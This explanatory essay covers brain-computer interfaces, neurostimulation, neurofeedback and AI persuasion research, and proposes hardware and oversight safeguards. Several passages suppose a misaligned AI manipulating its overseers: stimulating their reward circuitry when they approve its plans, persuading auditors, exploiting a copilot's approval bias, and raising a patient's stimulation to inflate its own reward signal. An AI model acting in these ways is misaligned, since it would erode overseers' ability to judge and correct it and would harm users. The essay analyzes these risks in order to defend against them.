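Ballesta's team measured a bias in choices the monkeys made during stimulation, but stimulating the reward system can also change an animal's later choices. *Activation of brain region can change a monkey's choice* (2014), a news report, describes experiments on the ventral tegmental area, a group of neurons at the base of the midbrain that is important for learning and motivation.

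In a conference abstract, Arsenault and Vanduffel (2014) report that stimulating monkeys' midbrains changed which of two images they chose. A monkey chose between the images and got juice half the time, whichever it picked. The researchers used the first 400 trials to find out which image it preferred. They then stimulated its midbrain for a fifth of a second after half of its choices of the other image, and later switched the stimulation to the image it had originally preferred.

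The researchers also fitted computer models of learning to two monkeys' choices. The models fitted better with stimulation as the reward than with juice as the reward. According to the models, the monkeys learned more slowly from stimulation but then chose the more valuable image more consistently.

In another experiment, the monkeys only watched the images, and stimulation paired with an image made them more likely to choose it later. So an animal can learn to want something without having chosen it before. If people respond the same way, an implant could change what they want while they are browsing.

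Other researchers have used light instead of current. In optogenetics, they genetically modify chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off, which avoids exciting everything near an electrode. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that promised the same drink, and they came to place more value on the cue that also brought stimulation of dopamine neurons. In *Laterodorsal tegmentum–ventral tegmental area projections encode positive reinforcement signals*, Coimbra, Domingues and colleagues (2021) stimulated a pathway into the ventral tegmental area in rats. The rats came to prefer the reward paired with the light over an otherwise equal one, and they worked harder to get it. Inhibiting the pathway had the opposite effects.

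Working harder for a reward is a sign of wanting it more, but not necessarily of enjoying it more. That distinction would matter little to an AI seeking approval. With an electrode in the right place, it could deliver a pulse whenever its overseer approved a plan, and the overseer might start approving plans more readily without hearing any new argument for them. But these animals were choosing between pictures or between drinks, while judging a plan also involves reading it and thinking of objections. A stronger urge to approve might not stop a careful person from noticing a serious flaw.

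### Rewarding people for brain activity they don't understand

An AI might be able to change a person's preferences with hardware that only reads from the brain. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016) used decoded neurofeedback. A computer decodes a person's brain activity and rewards the person for producing a particular pattern, so participants change their own brain activity.

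On the first day, participants rated how much they liked 400 faces on a scale from 1 to 10. On another day, they rated 240 faces again in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used these scans to train a decoder for each person that estimated ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surfaces of the two halves of the brain. They chose this region because its activity had predicted ratings best in a pilot experiment with three other people.

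Participants then trained for three days. In each trial, they saw one of 15 faces that they had rated as neutral, and then tried to "somehow regulate their brain activity" to make a green disk as large as possible. They got no advice on how to do this, but a larger disk earned them a larger bonus. The disk grew when the decoder estimated that they liked the face more, for 12 participants, or less, for another 12. Everyone got the same instructions, and no participant knew which group they were in or what the disk measured.

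Twenty minutes after training ended, participants rated the faces again. Those trained upward liked the 15 faces more than before, and those trained downward liked them less. The average change divided by its standard deviation across people was about 1.4 in the upward group and about 1.0 in the downward group. Ratings did not change significantly in either group for 15 other neutral faces that had not appeared in training, or in a control group of six people who saw the same pictures without neurofeedback.

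In interviews afterward, none of the participants gave answers that showed any understanding of the experiment. After the researchers explained how the disk worked, participants guessed which group they had been in no better than chance. The bonuses can't account for the changes either, because the groups earned similar amounts but changed in opposite directions.

The two groups' opposite shifts are the best evidence in the experiment, since seeing the same faces repeatedly or getting tired should have affected both groups alike. The control group alone is too small to rule out much. People whose decoded activity shifted further also changed their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.57 after adjusting for group. But the experiment included only 24 people and tested only neutral faces, soon after training. The results don't show how long the change lasted or whether the method could alter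 a strong preference or a political opinion.

Shibata and colleagues also found that ratings changed by about as much as the decoder's estimates did. Developers who hoped to detect preference tampering by comparing brain signals with users' reports would have missed it here, because the two still agreed after training had changed both.

The program that controlled the disk turned brain activity into a number and displayed the result, which required no understanding of the participants. A game that awarded points for a decoded signal of liking could therefore change its players' tastes even if nobody had designed it to. For now, this is unlikely outside a laboratory because it requires a scanner and a decoder fitted to each person. A consumer EEG headset would also have trouble picking out the relevant pattern, which was spread across small points inside one brain region.

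### Text chosen by a model of the brain

Brain data can shape what people see even when they aren't connected to a device. Developers can train a model to predict the brain's response to a sentence, then show people the sentences with the highest or lowest predicted responses from a large set. In 2024, Tuckute and colleagues used a language model this way to pick sentences that raise or lower activity in the brain's language network.

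This approach is possible because the internal activity of language models predicts human brain activity when people process language, as *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* explains. Models like RABBiT, which need little or no new data from each person, would make the approach easier to use on many people.

But activity in the language network doesn't measure agreement. A strange or hard-to-follow sentence might raise it without changing the reader's opinions. To design persuasive text, developers would need to predict a signal linked to what people want or believe. The best candidate so far is accumbens activity, but it predicts people's choices only weakly, and a model that predicted accumbens activity from text would add its own errors.

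### Persuasion by conversation

AI systems can already change people's minds by talking to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

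*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practice against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted opinions, and check what the AI would have said at any point. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

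| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | n/a |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, who were very bad at noticing false ones. In the 2025 experiments, too, the most persuasive versions of the AI were less accurate, with nearly 30% of their claims false, compared with 16% on average.

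Conversation can also change behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on actions such as donating money. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, participants gave about 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers and about 21 pence more after talking to an AI.

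Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All these people had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to wait for a chance to raise its topic. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people in the US, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive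 conversation on the subject.

The eight weeks of stealth moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a $1,500 monthly payment.

The chatbot's lack of opportunities to discuss basic income explains much of this difference. The stealth group had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot, but basic income never came up for 40% of its members, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the effect came entirely from the other 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument, even from a chatbot that people have used for weeks.

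### How much an interface would add

An AI that read its user's brain activity would know more about that user, but knowing more about people has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a person's initial opinion, reasons for holding it, age and political views. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

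Brain signals might instead help an AI choose its next message, but to be worth collecting, they would have to improve on what programs can already learn from people's behavior and the text of conversations. Hackenburg's team used 56,283 conversations to train a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models with only basic training in conversation, but by only about 0.6 points for models from leading developers. Detailed feedback on past conversations also did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. These results don't put a firm limit on what brain signals could add, because neither the debaters nor the models could see a listener's reaction to each sentence as it arrived.

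An AI's main advantage over people seems to be the amount of information it can deliver. Reading the user's brain would also do little to increase that amount, because the user still has to read the words.

Methods that bypass argument could add more. Velez's stealth chatbot had to find a natural opening, and its users could disagree with what they read, whereas Shibata's participants didn't know that anyone was trying to change their opinion. But the neurofeedback worked by pairing brain activity with particular faces, and the midbrain stimulation in monkeys by pairing a pulse with a particular image. To change a political opinion with either method, an AI would still need the subject to come up, or at least need to know when the person was thinking about it.

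These experiments don't show which method is stronger. Shibata's figure of 1.4 standard deviations can't be compared directly with the 0.36 for an open conversation, because the first divides the average change by how much changes varied between people, while the second divides it by how much opinions varied. The experiments also differed in how firmly people held the preference, and someone who is neutral about a stranger's face has little reason to resist liking it.

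An interface would probably make the most difference to an AI with few people to learn from. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a brain signal reduced the tries needed to compare two wordings from about 1,560 of each to about 63 of each. A stealth chatbot that raised its subject with a given user three times in eight weeks would still need more than six years to make those 126 tries. A company with millions of users could spread the tests among them, but it could just as easily collect 3,120 ordinary answers, so it would hardly need the brain signal.

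An AI's overseers read its plans as part of their job, so the AI doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. The weak results for stealth persuasion are therefore less reassuring about overseers than about voters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the judgments of the people who audit it, and this would not require a brain-computer interface. On the other hand, the AI may have only a handful of overseers to experiment on, and they may be more skeptical than paid volunteers. They can also check the AI's claims with colleagues or other software.

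In every experiment here, researchers decided what should change. They picked the image, whether people should like a face more or less, or the side of the argument. An AI with its own goals would have to work out which change in a person would help it, make that change, and keep the person and its developers from noticing. The experiments provide evidence about parts of the second step, making the change, but very little about whether an AI would attempt any of this.

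The stealth chatbot comes closest, since it had to avoid suspicion. But the researchers told it what to argue, limited it to at most one attempt per relevant session, and used another model to remove some of the remarks that sounded forced. A system with more freedom might create its own opportunities to persuade and have a larger effect. Users might also notice, as they did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

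## Implants in use and what patients report

An AI built into a brain-computer interface helps to produce whatever its user does or says through it, so it would not have to wait for an opening, as Velez's stealth chatbot does. By November 2025, roughly 90 people had received implants to control computers, robotic arms or synthetic voices, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* Far more people have deep brain stimulators. *Ethische aandachtspunten bij de verdere ontwikkeling van psychiatrische diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch essay on research ethics, cites an estimate of over 208,000.

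### Dividing control between user and program

In shared control, a program helps carry out a decoded command. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes several levels. At the lowest, the software only alerts the user to what its sensors detect, such as a wall ahead of a wheelchair. At higher levels, it stops the device in an emergency, steers around obstacles or does part of the navigation. Some systems go further and carry out a whole prepared task as soon as they detect a particular mental state.

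Engineers at UCLA have tested AI "copilots" that continuously help users control a device. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test with four people wearing EEG caps. One was paralyzed from the waist down, and the others had no movement problems. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

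A decoder turned each person's EEG into movements of the cursor or arm. Meanwhile, a separate program tracked those movements with a camera, guessed what the person was trying to do, and helped them do it. The program can guess this because people's actions are quite predictable once their goal is known, as the neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández explains in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. With only eight possible targets, the user just has to indicate one, and the program can work out the path.

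The paralyzed participant controlled the cursor 3.9 times as well with a copilot as without one, and the others improved by a factor of 2.1, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. He also finished the block task, which he could not do without help, in about six and a half minutes. These are large gains for a device that needs no surgery. But Fernández points out that only one patient took part and that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The researchers also set the goals, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user wants something the program does not account for.

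Fernández says that this kind of AI helps people without taking control away from them. That is true when it guesses correctly, but when it guesses wrong, the user has to work against it. Suppose an overseer uses a similar program to approve or reject an AI's plans, and the program also takes account of the overseer's habits. The overseer has approved 95% of plans so far but is now trying to reject one. The decoder, which is right 90% of the time, reports a rejection. By Bayes' rule, the program's estimate of the probability that the overseer wants to approve is

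0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

So the program would help approve the plan. It would be least reliable in the rare cases where the overseer's decision mattered most. If the overseer signaled rejection again, and the decoder's errors were independent, the estimate would fall to 19%. Developers could also make the program ignore past habits whenever it detected a possible rejection.

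*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, but that users preferred to have more control themselves. Speed and accuracy therefore don't fully measure how well a shared-control device serves its user.

### Speech implants and their users' corrections

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move and speak. Over nearly two years, he used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, according to UC Davis Health (2026). He produced more than 183,000 sentences with it, at an average of 56 words a minute.

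Harrell tries to speak, and a decoder turns the resulting brain activity into text, which a computer reads aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, an earlier version of the decoder generated the 100 most likely sentences, then ranked them using several programs, including a large language model. Language models rate common phrases as more likely than odd ones, so an unusual remark needs a clearer brain signal to rank first. The same bias toward the expected would make a copilot misread a rare rejection.

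Harrell can catch the resulting mistakes because he knows what he was trying to say. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that he could rate the accuracy of each statement and correct it with a cursor. He rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. The remaining 8% amount to nearly 15,000 sentences, so he encountered mistakes regularly, although more than 99% of words were correct in controlled tests. His ratings are especially useful evidence because they cover things he chose to say himself, for which only he knew the right words.

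Neuralink is testing its own speech implant in a trial called VOICE, which began in October 2025 and should end in October 2028 (FDAAA TrialsTracker, *NCT07224256*). The third participant is Terry, a man with ALS. He communicates by thinking words that the implant turns into speech, according to *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026).

On October 28, 2026, Neuralink announced that one participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The error rate was 5.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. These figures appear in the Chinese news report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026). Neuralink plans to recruit about six people who have lost the ability to communicate because of ALS, a spinal cord injury or a stroke. The trial's main outcome is safety during the first year, and speech performance is a secondary outcome.

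An error rate of 5.8% is more noticeable in whole sentences. Harrell's sentences average about 11 words. If each word had an independent 5.8% chance of being wrong, about 48% of sentences that long would contain a mistake, compared with about 10% at an error rate of 1%. The true share is probably lower than 48% because errors tend to cluster. As 凤凰网 points out, Neuralink also did not say what kind of task the participant was doing. Copying a sentence from a screen tests decoding but doesn't show whether someone can use the device to say what they mean.

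In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had progressed beyond copying to choosing her own words, answering open-ended questions, and talking to her grandchildren on the phone.

### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He uses the implant to move a cursor. In 2025, he invited questions on X, Musk's social network, and used Musk's chatbot Grok to turn his text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

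Sometimes the AI supplied the idea as well as the wording. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Bradford Smith picked a suggested reply recommending a bouquet of carrots. Smith was delighted with it and freely said it wasn't his idea.

Choosing one of four drafts conveys two bits of information. A 50-word reply contains about 250 bits, at one bit per character, so the chatbot determines almost all of the wording. This may be fine if one of the drafts matches what the user meant. Harrell can compare each decoded sentence with the one he tried to say, but someone choosing between drafts may never have had an answer of their own in mind.

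| Device | What the user supplies | What the software supplies | How the user can spot a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA's copilots | A noisy signal of direction | A guess at the goal and help reaching it | The cursor or arm goes to the wrong place |
| Harrell's speech implant | An attempt to say a sentence | A choice among likely sentences | The sentence differs from the one he tried to say |
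| A chatbot that drafts replies | A short text, or a choice between drafts | The wording and sometimes the idea | The reply doesn't seem like something the user would say |

The check in the last row is the weakest, because a suggestion can change what the user would say. The ethicist Nita Farahany told Scientific American that people absorb what they express into their identity, so a chatbot that handled all of someone's communication would shape how they think. Bradford Smith's case doesn't test this claim. Many people without implants also send AI-drafted replies, but someone who depends on an implant to communicate has fewer chances to speak without AI's help.

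The company that makes the chatbot could also influence its users' replies. Tangermann asks whether Musk, who controlled Neuralink, X and the company behind Grok, could influence Bradford Smith's answers, but gives no evidence that he did. In May 2025, though, Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa, and anyone using it to draft replies would have had to catch those claims to avoid sending them under their own name.

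In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, the philosopher Florian Richter (2026) distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy, and argues that people can delegate the lower levels to a device without threatening their moral autonomy. Steering a cursor is clearly operational. Drafting text is harder to classify, because the same software that suggests a gift could also suggest what its user thinks of a new law.

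### Actions that seem to happen by themselves

People normally notice when someone else controls their actions because they lose their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what they do. A person using a brain-computer interface can have this feeling about an action they didn't cause, or lack it about one they did.

Nancy Smith had played the piano before a car crash in 2008 left her paralyzed from the neck down. Years later, she received implants in her motor cortex and in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, a decoder turned her brain activity into notes, which let her play simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". But she felt as if the keys "just automatically hit themselves" and the system knew the tune.

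Richard Andersen, who led the trial, told Scientific American that the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to. On this account, she caused the notes but didn't feel that she had. Another explanation is that the software might have learned a familiar tune well enough to play it with little help from her. Her description alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

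Andersen's group has also recorded from the parietal cortex of a person playing blackjack. Some neurons tracked the total value of the player's hand, and others became active when the player decided whether to take another card. This comes closer to reading a decision than cursor decoding does. But blackjack has fixed rules and a clear aim, so the recordings show how someone pursues a goal without showing which goals they care about.

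Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, says the company has found a signal that appears just before a user selects an option by mistake. Software could use this signal to correct the mistake automatically, or to pause and ask the user to confirm. Automatic correction would be faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, describes a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. He wonders whether people who hand over some control will find the resulting actions alien, or will begin to feel that they wanted them all along. In the second case, they will stop noticing the AI's influence.

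Laboratory experiments have begun to show what produces this feeling. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) studied a man paralyzed in all four limbs who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. He tried to make one of four hand movements, such as closing his hand. A decoder identified the movement, and a sleeve on his arm stimulated his muscles to produce either that movement or its opposite. He couldn't see his own hand, but he saw a virtual one that also made either the decoded movement or its opposite. He then said whether he had generated the movement.

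He consistently said that he had when both the felt and the seen movement matched the decoded one, and that he had not when neither did. When only one matched, his answers were mixed, and which one matched made almost no difference.

In those mixed cases, a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex helped to predict his answer. About a quarter of a second before a movement, the rhythm tended to be at one point in its cycle if he later claimed the movement as his own, and at roughly the opposite point if he did not. The same pattern predicted when he thought a movement had happened, which is a less direct measure of agency.

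Bertoni and colleagues then had 30 healthy people wear EEG caps and imagine closing a hand to make a virtual hand close. In two-thirds of the trials, without the participants knowing, the interface was a sham and the virtual hand closed regardless of their brain activity. After each movement, participants rated their sense of agency from 1 to 9, and the timing of a similar rhythm in areas that control movement again predicted their ratings. So people's sense of control over a movement depended partly on a brain rhythm that had no influence on whether the movement happened. The rhythm also predicted whether another 10 people felt agency when they lifted a finger and saw a virtual hand copy them after a delay.

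Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, note that brain-computer interfaces provide no sensations from a moving body, are harder to control than one's own hands, and tire people out.

An AI could in principle track the rhythm and time its actions so that users felt responsible for them. Designers of prosthetic hands might want this, because it could make an artificial hand feel more natural. But Bertoni and colleagues observed the rhythm without changing it, so it may be a sign of something else that produces the feeling. They also studied simple hand movements, and people may judge differently whether a sentence or a decision is their own. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on users to report when an AI has taken over. Records of what the decoder detected and what the software added would be better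 evidence.

### Choosing between mania and immobility

Deep brain stimulation can change what people want, whereas the software in the cases so far interpreted or completed what they were trying to do. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer didn't help.

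When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgment came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both a clear mind and the ability to move. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the psychiatric ward and was then legally committed.

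In other patients, stimulation has affected impulses more than mood. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery on the same structure, began attacking medical staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and doctors controlled it with an antipsychotic. The review also mentions patients who became pathological gamblers.

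Some patients notice that something is wrong. Richter reports that people have said "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll" after stimulation for Parkinson's disease. But the manic man had lost insight into his condition, and a person in that state can't be expected to report the problem.

Other people enjoy the change and want more of it. In 2012, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins described such a patient in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Some of the settings his doctor tried made him feel extremely happy. He later asked for a higher setting to feel a little happier in the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

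The nucleus accumbens is also one of the main areas where researchers try to read value. Suppose an AI controlled this man's stimulator and scored itself by activity linked to reward. It could raise its score by increasing the current, and he would sincerely ask it to. It would not need to deceive him or hide anything from its developers. A rule against changing people without their consent would not prevent this, but a doctor with the authority to refuse could.

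Patients already have less control over stimulation than over most treatments. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) points out that people can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist's advice at any time, but largely depend on their doctor to adjust a stimulator. Giving patients the controls would make them more independent, but would also let someone in an altered state prolong it.

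### An implant that only gives advice

A device can change how people see themselves without stimulating the brain. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that monitored their brain activity and warned them when a seizure was likely, so they could take medication or move somewhere safe.

Some patients with implants felt more confident and more in control of their lives. One woman came to feel that the device was part of her, and she felt a deep loss when surgeons removed it after the company behind it ran out of money. Another patient's implant left them severely distressed and feeling that they had lost control.

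The interviews are relevant to AI because the device influenced people only through the information it gave them. Someone who has learned to trust an implant's warnings about seizures may also trust its other advice, even when that advice is less reliable. Distress at losing the implant could also make its user reluctant to switch it off, which would weaken an important safeguard even if the AI didn't intend it. But the six people interviewed had epilepsy, which gave them an unusually strong reason to value the device, and their attachment may be reasonable, since it made their lives safer.

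### Which state an AI should learn from

An AI that learned values from the manic man's brain while his stimulator was on might conclude that he wanted to keep spending. If it learned from him with the stimulator off, it would find that he preferred the psychiatric ward to being bedridden, even though he knew he would be manic there. These conclusions are compatible, because he could accept mania in order to be able to move and still not endorse everything he would want while manic.

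The man would probably also have chosen to keep the stimulator on while manic, so he might have made the same choice in both states. That would not mean he should control his bank account while manic. An AI could follow the treatment decision he made when clear-minded. While he was manic, it could help him with ordinary wishes, such as what to eat, but refuse to help him borrow money. To do this, it would need to know which state he was in, and brain recordings might help with that even if they revealed little about his values.

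Philosophers disagree about what made the man's choice important. Kraemer thinks it had more to do with authenticity, or being true to himself, while Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter considers both readings somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relies on the testimony of a single patient. The disagreement matters for AI because a manic person may feel fully authentic while lacking the judgment to make decisions. A system that measured how strongly such a person identified with a wish would then be wrong about what they value.

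Serving the person as they were before the device changed them would protect someone whom stimulation had made aggressive, but it would fail many psychiatric patients, just like Carroll and colleagues' patient who dreads treatment and is later glad of it. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that obsessive-compulsive disorder or anorexia can itself distort a person's identity, so a change after treatment may be a recovery. They think the important question is whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. They also note that divorce and bereavement force people to revise their view of themselves too.

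That question is useful for doctors but risky as a target for an AI. The patient who wanted to be happier might well have called the higher setting liberating. An AI that could adjust the setting could also influence how the patient answered the question.

Another option is to learn from people only when doctors consider them competent, as the doctors did with the manic man. This gives sensible results in his case, but some people have no suitable period. Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues warn that people with severe addictions may alternate between intoxication and withdrawal, with too little time, if any, to make a careful decision in between. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's main example of someone who lacks autonomy is an addict who does not want to be addicted. Ben resembles this addict, but he can say between cigarettes that he wants to quit.

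Competence is also a judgment about how someone reasons, so it can't settle which values are right. For example, a person might be competent both before and after a successful treatment for depression but want different things. An AI could keep separate records of what the person wanted in each state and show them the differences, leaving the decision to the person and their doctor. It should not also control the stimulator, because it could then choose which state the person was in when they decided.

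### How common such changes are

A case report can show that an effect is possible. It can also give good evidence of the cause if the effect disappears when doctors turn the stimulation down, as it did with the manic man. But doctors are more likely to write about unusual cases and may leave others unreported, so ten reports of mania could represent 10 cases or 10,000. The reports also don't show how many patients had the same treatment without the problem.

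In 2006, Temel and colleagues reviewed studies of about 1,400 people with Parkinson's disease who had stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. About 4% had developed mania or a milder form of it, and about 8% had become depressed. Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also affect mood and impulses, so stimulation may not have caused all of these cases. Doctors can usually adjust the settings or medication, so few patients face as stark a choice as the manic man did.

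Much less is known about stimulation for psychiatric conditions. Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues report that the best evidence for using it to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder came from one randomized trial with 16 patients. If a side effect occurs in 4% of patients, there is a 52% chance that none of the 16 would have it. An international registry of people with Tourette syndrome had data on 340 patients, enough to expect about 14 cases of such an effect. Leentjens and colleagues want similar registries for other conditions, partly because doctors may be more likely to publish treatments that went well.

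Interviews have their own limits. Richter points out that researchers and patients may mean different things by words like "autonomy", since one may be thinking of independence and the other of self-determination. Patients who are grateful for a device may also play down its faults.

All these methods work best for changes that someone notices. Doctors record mania, and families report theft and gambling debts, but probably nobody would report that a patient had become slightly more willing to agree with suggestions. An AI seeking approval would need only a small change of this kind. To detect such a change, researchers could ask people with stimulators to make the same decisions at different settings, without telling them which setting was active, and include some proposals that a careful person should reject.

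## Technical and legal limits on neural interfaces

Testing people at different stimulator settings could show that a device had changed their decisions, but only after it had done so. Limits on the hardware, or on the companies that sell it, might prevent such changes and ideally would still let an AI learn what people value. An AI could influence a user by stimulating the brain or by testing messages and watching the reaction, and it could learn in training that changing people raises its score. A limit that prevents one of these may not affect the others.

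### Read-only hardware and local decoding

A read-only device has amplifiers that measure voltage but no circuit that can send current back through the electrodes, and a software update can't add one. This doesn't hinder value learning, which needs only recordings. But the AI can still influence the user without electrical stimulation, as Shibata's neurofeedback did.

Read-only hardware also can't treat tremor or give a prosthetic hand a sense of touch. A patient who needs stimulation could use a separate stimulator with no connection to the AI.

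A decoder can run on the implant or on a small computer the user carries, and send out only its results. This keeps the raw recordings away from employers, hackers and governments that might analyze them for other purposes. Chen and colleagues recommend a related method, federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. The recordings stay private, but the shared model could still learn which messages produce the strongest response.

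Local decoding protects privacy better than it prevents manipulation, because an AI needs only a score for each message to improve its messages, and a device built for neural feedback would supply those scores. If devices instead released only a weekly average, a chatbot could not adjust each message to the user's last reaction. Developers could still compare two versions of the chatbot across many users, but they would lose most of the information about which answers people valued.

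### Limits on stimulation

Some patients benefit from devices that stimulate the brain, and engineers can limit the charge these devices deliver. The charge in a pulse is its current multiplied by its duration. If the circuit cannot exceed 3 milliamps, 60 microseconds per pulse and 130 pulses per second, it can deliver at most 0.18 microcoulombs per pulse and about 23 microcoulombs per second, regardless of the software's commands. Because patients need different doses, a doctor would have to set these limits with a tool that the AI cannot access.

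Limits on stimulation would stop an AI from raising the current until its user was blissful or in pain. They would protect users less from small doses, since weak currents and brief, well-timed pulses were enough to bias monkeys' choices. An AI could stay within every limit and still deliver a pulse whenever its user agreed with it.

Preventing this would mean separating the stimulator's controller from the AI chatbot. The controller would see only the brain activity it needs to treat the illness, and the chatbot could not send it instructions. A small risk would remain if the controller responded to signs of stress, because the chatbot could trigger stimulation by upsetting the user.

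### An off switch the user holds

An off switch should cut the power or the connection directly, without relying on the software it is supposed to stop. It could then end any kind of influence, but only if the user wanted it to. The man whose stimulator made him manic and the patient who asked for a happier setting probably would not have switched their devices off.

Switching off can also harm the user. Someone who speaks through an implant would lose their voice, and a patient with severe Parkinson's disease might be unable to move. Some users could not press a button. A safer design might return to a constant setting chosen by a doctor, let a trusted person hold a second switch, and restart the AI's control only if the user agreed while it was off. This would protect people whose judgment recovers quickly when the stimulation changes, but not those with lasting effects.

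### Decoding inner speech

Engineers can also limit which thoughts a decoder turns into output. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of a person's inner speech a speech implant can pick up, and how to stop it from revealing words the person meant to keep private.

The study's four participants, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke, had electrodes in the motor cortex. The researchers recorded their brain activity while they tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. In three participants, a decoder identified the words better than chance in every condition. Inner speech produced much the same patterns as attempted speech, but weaker.

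Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14%, 24% and 33% of the words wrong for the three participants. With 125,000 words, tested with two of the participants, error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it, because imagining took less effort and looked more natural.

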